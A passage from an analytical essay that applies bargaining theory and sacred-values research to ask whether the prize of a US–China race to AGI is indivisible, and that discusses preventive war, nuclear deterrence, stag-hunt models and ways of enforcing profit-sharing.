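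### Offers of money and offers of respect

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested how people respond to offers to pay them for giving up something sacred. They described hypothetical peace deals to about 600 Jewish settlers, more than 500 Palestinian refugees and about 700 Palestinian students. In the basic version, the participant's own side gave up something many of its members held sacred, such as the settlers' claim to the West Bank or the refugees' right to return to the homes their families had lost. A second version added money or another material benefit. In a third, the other side made a symbolic sacrifice over one of its own sacred values.

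Ginges and colleagues found that, among people who held the right of return sacred, adding money to the deal increased support for violent opposition. If the right of return were an ordinary good, the money should have made the deal more acceptable. A symbolic sacrifice by the other side reduced support for violent opposition, even though it gave participants no material benefit.

Some leaders reacted the same way. In *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution* (2007), Atran, Axelrod and Davis describe an interview with Mousa Abu Marzook, a senior figure in Hamas. He rejected a peace deal without the right of return, and grew angry when the interviewers added American aid to the offer. When they suggested an Israeli apology for 1948 instead, he said that would be important as a beginning but not enough.

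Atran later reported the same backfire effect over Iran's right to nuclear capability, in an article quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012). That case supports Goddard's argument, because nuclear technology is modern and people must have come to treat the issue as sacred fairly recently. Much of this research comes from one group of collaborators, so the later studies extend the result to new issues more than they check it independently. All of them also measure what people say about deals, and an angry answer on a questionnaire is weak evidence that someone would decide to fight.

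*Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* reports more hopeful results from another survey, which estimated how representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians would value 256 possible deals. Both groups preferred 55 of the deals to the status quo, and unrestricted access to holy sites for everyone was among the popular terms. People can share access to a site even if they cannot share ownership of it, at least where they do not consider the mere presence of outsiders an offence.

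### When drawing lots is itself an affront

Powell objects that this line of work explains hard bargaining but not war. A side that holds a place sacred will demand all of it and refuse to be bought off. But both sides should still prefer a lottery to fighting, because a lottery destroys nothing. None of Hassner's three conditions rules this out, since the winner of the lottery gets the whole site and nobody has to accept a substitute.

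But a lottery may itself be offensive. A believer may think that gambling for a holy place demeans it, and a politician who has spent years calling a province inseparable from the nation cannot easily agree to let a coin toss decide who gets it.

The running example can illustrate this reply, though its numbers are not a published result. Suppose that using a coin toss lowers the value of the prize by k, so the winner gets something worth 100 − k. The toss is then worth (100 − k)/2 to each side. War is still worth 30, so the toss is better only if k is below 40. If k is 50, the toss is worth 25 and both sides would rather fight, even with an enforcer they trust completely, so the war would not be a commitment problem. If taking part in the toss also hurts the loser by k, the toss is worth only 50 − k to each side, and it is better than war only if k is below 20.

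War can defile a holy place too, which strengthens Powell's argument. If taking the site by bloodshed lowers its value by w, a coin toss that taints only the winner's prize is still better than war until k reaches 40 + w. The reply therefore works only if people find the lottery much more degrading than the fighting. Some might, because soldiers who die for a shrine can seem to honour it. The 2007 experiments did not include a lottery, so we cannot estimate k from them.

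If B feels insulted at being paid, the insult works like the political penalty for selling in the Cuban case, and an insult worth more than 40 rules out every payment. Raising the offer may not help if a bigger bribe is a bigger insult, which could explain the angry response to money. A symbolic concession, such as an apology, could make a side payment possible where money alone might fail. If an apology cut an insult of 50 to 30, B's minimum would fall from 80 to 60, and any payment between 60 and A's limit of 70 would suit both sides, provided A didn't much mind apologizing.

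Drawing lots does not always cause offence. In the Book of Joshua, the Israelites divide the promised land among their tribes by lot and accept the result as God's decision. Those tribes shared one God and one set of priests to supervise the draw, whereas two rival faiths would first have to agree on a procedure that both regarded as legitimate.

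## Is the prize of a race to AGI indivisible?

The winner-take-all view of the AGI race is mainly a claim about power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that AGI would soon lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human level, and that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Writers on the subject call such dominance a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival or coalition can resist its holder.

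Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the same idea mathematically and describes the first mover as "effectively liquidating the sovereignty of the second mover". An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, draws on this idea and adds that everyone shares the risk of extinction while "the prize of supremacy is exclusive to the winner".

### What "winner-take-all" could mean

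The phrase "winner-take-all" combines three claims: that only one side can be first, that the benefits cannot be shared, and that nobody could enforce a promise to share them. Only the second is about indivisibility. Although every race has one winner, the others may still benefit. Britain's early lead in railways, for example, did not stop other countries from building their own.

Most of what AGI might bring is easy to share. States can divide income, ration computing power by the hour, and copy software without taking it from its first owner. Dominance is harder to share, because two states cannot each dominate the other. But it is an indivisible stake only between states that want it for its own sake, and a state may want it mainly to keep its rival from having it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume that states race out of fear for their survival. If that is right,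 both states could be safe as long as neither became dominant.

Tan's model also treats the prize as something states could divide. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to its owner, costs 10 to build, and has an even chance of being safe. If it is unsafe, both states lose 200, whichever built it. The state that builds first can expect 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 − 10 = −60. The state that waits gets none of the prize and still faces the catastrophe, so it can expect −100. Both states expect a loss, but building first makes that loss 40 smaller. If each state would lose 2,000 in a catastrophe instead, the difference would still be 40, because both suffer that loss whichever builds first. Tan calls the range of cases in which states race despite an expected loss the "suicide region".

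The slower state's share of the prize is a variable in the model, and Tan sets it close to zero. If the state that built AGI had to hand over 40 percent, both states would expect a payoff of −80 and neither would gain by going first. Tan therefore recommends a windfall clause, a treaty that redistributes the profits of AGI. Such a treaty is possible only if the prize can be divided, and even then it could fail because nobody can make the winner pay.

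### Why the winner might break a promise to share

Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, describes this as a commitment problem. He thinks a state that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, after which nobody could punish it for breaking its treaties. Other countries would much prefer a guaranteed share of the new wealth to nuclear war, but nobody could guarantee them one. Delaney mentions indivisibility only in a footnote, where he agrees with Fearon that it is the less convincing explanation.

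This reverses the problem with the coin toss, where the loser was tempted to break the agreement. A state facing a decisive strategic advantage has no chance of victory, so war is worth −20 to it and it will accept any deal, even one that gives it nothing. Now the winner is tempted to break the agreement, because it can keep all 100 whatever it promised.

A state that expects to lose the race therefore has a reason to act before it ends. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to threaten a dangerous AI project with sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They hope this threat will deter every state from trying to gain a "strategic monopoly" on power.

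Katzke and Futerman use the same reasoning to argue against Americans who want to race. If superintelligence would be as powerful as those Americans claim, China would have a reason to attack before the United States finished building it. China might hold back if it did not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing either. It might fail to notice how far the American project had got, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide a project that large. Or it might think it could win the race, in which case the race would be too close for the United States to slow down and work on safety.

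### When preventive war would pay

Powell's condition for preventive war, D(1 − d) > d, roughly indicates when an attack would make sense. If the odds are even now, a decisive strategic advantage would raise the rival's chance of victory from 50 to 100 percent, so the shift in power, D, is 0.5.

If war would destroy a fifth of the disputed income (d = 0.2), the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2, so attacking is better. If it would destroy four-fifths, the left side is 0.1 and the right side is 0.8, so waiting is better. The two sides are equal when war would destroy one-third of the income. A state that believes it can stop its rival with a few limited strikes may therefore attack, while one that expects those strikes to start a nuclear war has a strong reason not to.

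However, the condition assumes that a later war would be as destructive as a war now. When war destroys 80 of the 100 a year, even a rival certain of victory would gain only 20 by fighting, so it might accept a deal that leaves the weaker state up to 80. But a state with a decisive advantage might be able to win without destroying anything, and could then demand all 100. Fighting now would be worth 0.5 × 20 = 10 a year to the weaker state, which is better than being left with nothing. On these figures, the weaker state would gain from even a very destructive preventive war, unless it also lost something besides the disputed income, such as the lives of its citizens. In a nuclear war it certainly would. The case for attacking therefore depends heavily on whether AGI would let its owner win a war without suffering nuclear retaliation.

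### Would AGI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Fearon thinks it probably would not, and explains why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. To escape retaliation, a state would have to destroy its rival's nuclear forces in one strike or stop nearly every weapon from getting through. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles all at once. Thousands of uncertain steps would need to work the first time, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand.

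The rival could also make the task harder by adding decoys or disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled in by land or sea. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with its adversaries', yet Fearon considers the country quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. He expects nuclear weapons to give the same protection against a state that AGI has made enormously rich.

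If Fearon is right, the loser of the race would keep some power to resist, so the shift in power would be smaller than 0.5 and the winner could not take everything. But nuclear threats would not enforce every promise, because a state can credibly threaten nuclear war over its survival but hardly over a missed payment under a profit-sharing treaty.

Fearon doubts the value of trying to define superintelligence, since he thinks it is something we cannot currently conceive of. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Fearon admits that his argument would fail if AGI made highly effective mind control possible. Even people who take the danger seriously differ widely on how likely it is. Delaney puts the chance that a lone superintelligent state gains a decisive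 advantage above 50 percent, while a commenter on his essay who had studied the question puts it below 10 percent. Fearon's case is most convincing if AI improves gradually, because many of his countermeasures take time to build.

The political scientist Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe AGI can do, so they may attack if they wrongly believe that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. He advises whichever state is ahead not to oversell AGI's military potential, though he notes that AI companies have strong incentives to oversell it to investors. Mistaken beliefs can also prevent war. Rendall and colleagues think many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and such policymakers are unlikely to risk a nuclear war over it.

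### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

States could avoid the problem of sharing the prize by agreeing not to build AGI. Many people think such an agreement would fail because the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building AGI regardless of what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither build it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post from August 2026, argues that a high enough risk of catastrophe makes the race a stag hunt, in which each side does best by holding back if the other does too.

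Suppose a state that wins the race safely gains 100, the other state loses 100, and both lose 900 in a catastrophe. If neither builds, both get 0. With a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, building alone is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 50, so each side would be tempted to break an agreement not to build. With a 20 percent risk, it is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 900 = −100, so neither side wants to build if the other holds back. The temptation to build alone disappears once the risk reaches 10 percent, which is the gain from winning divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from catastrophe (100/1,000).

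In this model, the harm from losing the race does not affect the 10 percent threshold, because a state cannot lose to a rival that is not building. But it does affect how much trust the two sides need. At a 20 percent risk, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to do the same. If the harm from losing were 500 instead of 100, that figure would rise to about 71 percent. This is why the post treats verification and assurance as the hard part.

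Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion and call the race a trust dilemma. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts with a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. In his models, repeated rounds and the threat of preemptive strikes worsen the outcome, but adding existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

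Tan responds to work of this kind by arguing that the race has already begun, so each state should assume its rival will keep going. The stag hunt model leads to the same conclusion for a state that is sure of this. At a 20 percent risk, the state's expected payoff is −180 if both build and −260 if only its rival does, so it should build. The two models differ on whether a state can still hope that its rival will stop, and calculating payoffs cannot settle that question.

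Readers of the August post raised another objection, that some decision-makers may value victory far more than in the example, for instance because they hope superintelligence will save them from ageing and death. If winning were worth 900, they would prefer mutual restraint only if the risk of catastrophe exceeded 50 percent.

### Could anyone enforce a deal to share?

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) objects that Tan's remedies require an authority that can coerce states, and that none exists. It proposes a voluntary scheme funded by the surplus from the race. But the scheme would have to collect the money before anyone gained a decisive advantage, since nobody could force the winner to pay afterwards. Even money held by an independent custodian might not be safe from a state that no coalition could resist.

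AI might provide the missing enforcement. Delaney suggests that better lie detection could show whether leaders mean to keep a treaty, or that developers could build a superintelligence that refuses to help its own government disempower other countries. More ambitiously, two rivals could jointly train and inspect an AI system and give it enough control over weapons to punish whichever side broke the agreement. They could then divide the prize, or draw lots for it, without relying on each other's promises.

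For this to work, both governments would have to trust the system. Inspecting an AI's internal workings does not reliably show how it will behave, and one side might secretly sabotage the joint training. Any test for sabotage would need checking too. A partial reply is that governments could accept the remaining risk if they preferred it to war or to the risk of losing the race.

Timing may be a bigger obstacle. A system to enforce a bargain would have to be ready before either side gained a decisive advantage, but the progress needed to build it could also bring that advantage closer. Rapid progress also makes preventive war more tempting in the meantime. And if the system worked, it might permanently enforce a bargain that suited only the two sides leading the race.

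A simpler approach would be to start sharing before anyone wins. Mueller notes that rewards work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a specialist in AI policy, suggests giving those who comply with safety standards early access to the commercial benefits of AI. A state that receives new chips or AI services every few months has something to lose by breaking the agreement, as did the Mafia families who could expect another construction contract. Regular sharing could also keep the two sides close enough in power that neither could safely cheat. The arrangement would become fragile if one side expected a sudden leap, because that side would have little reason to value the next instalment.

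### Does talk of a race make the prize look indivisible?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, warned in 2018 that the rhetoric of an AI race could itself be dangerous. That rhetoric has since become official, as in President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote. They find little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's later conclusion that the story of a US–China race for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

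Some of those actors have an interest in promoting this story. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a passage arguing that many of its prominent promoters stand to gain from investments and looser regulation, and that the actual AGI race is mostly among American companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI firms use the idea of an arms race to resist regulation, but says this happens in China as well as the United States.

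Goddard's theory suggests how such talk could make a divisible prize look indivisible. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so the phrase might reassure American readers, but Katzke and Futerman cite it as a clear reason for China and Russia to fear for their security. A politician who has told voters that second place means subjugation may also find it hard to defend a treaty that gives the rival a share.

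Rendall and colleagues do not use Goddard's theory, and applying it to AGI is an inference. The inference would be stronger if Chinese officials who favoured cooperation lost influence after American leaders made winner-take-all claims, or if leaders who had made such claims later rejected sharing deals that other leaders in similar positions accepted. An experiment could describe AGI to some participants as a race and to others as a shared project, then ask both groups about the same treaty. The main rival explanation is that politicians talk about a race because the two countries already distrust each other. To rule it out, researchers would need to show that the rhetoric changed first.

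So far the rhetoric has not prevented talks. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After they met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These agreements count against any strong version of the lock-in effect. But they concern dangers that both countries want to avoid, and neither requires the country leading the race to give anything up. The two presidents still disagreed about international rules, as the title of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) indicates.

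The dispute over advanced computer chips is closer to a dispute over the prize, because whoever has more of them can train and run more powerful AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the November meeting left the chip dispute unresolved. But governments can bargain over how many chips to sell, how powerful they may be and who may use them. The United States has already allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions, so at least one important ingredient of AGI is divisible.
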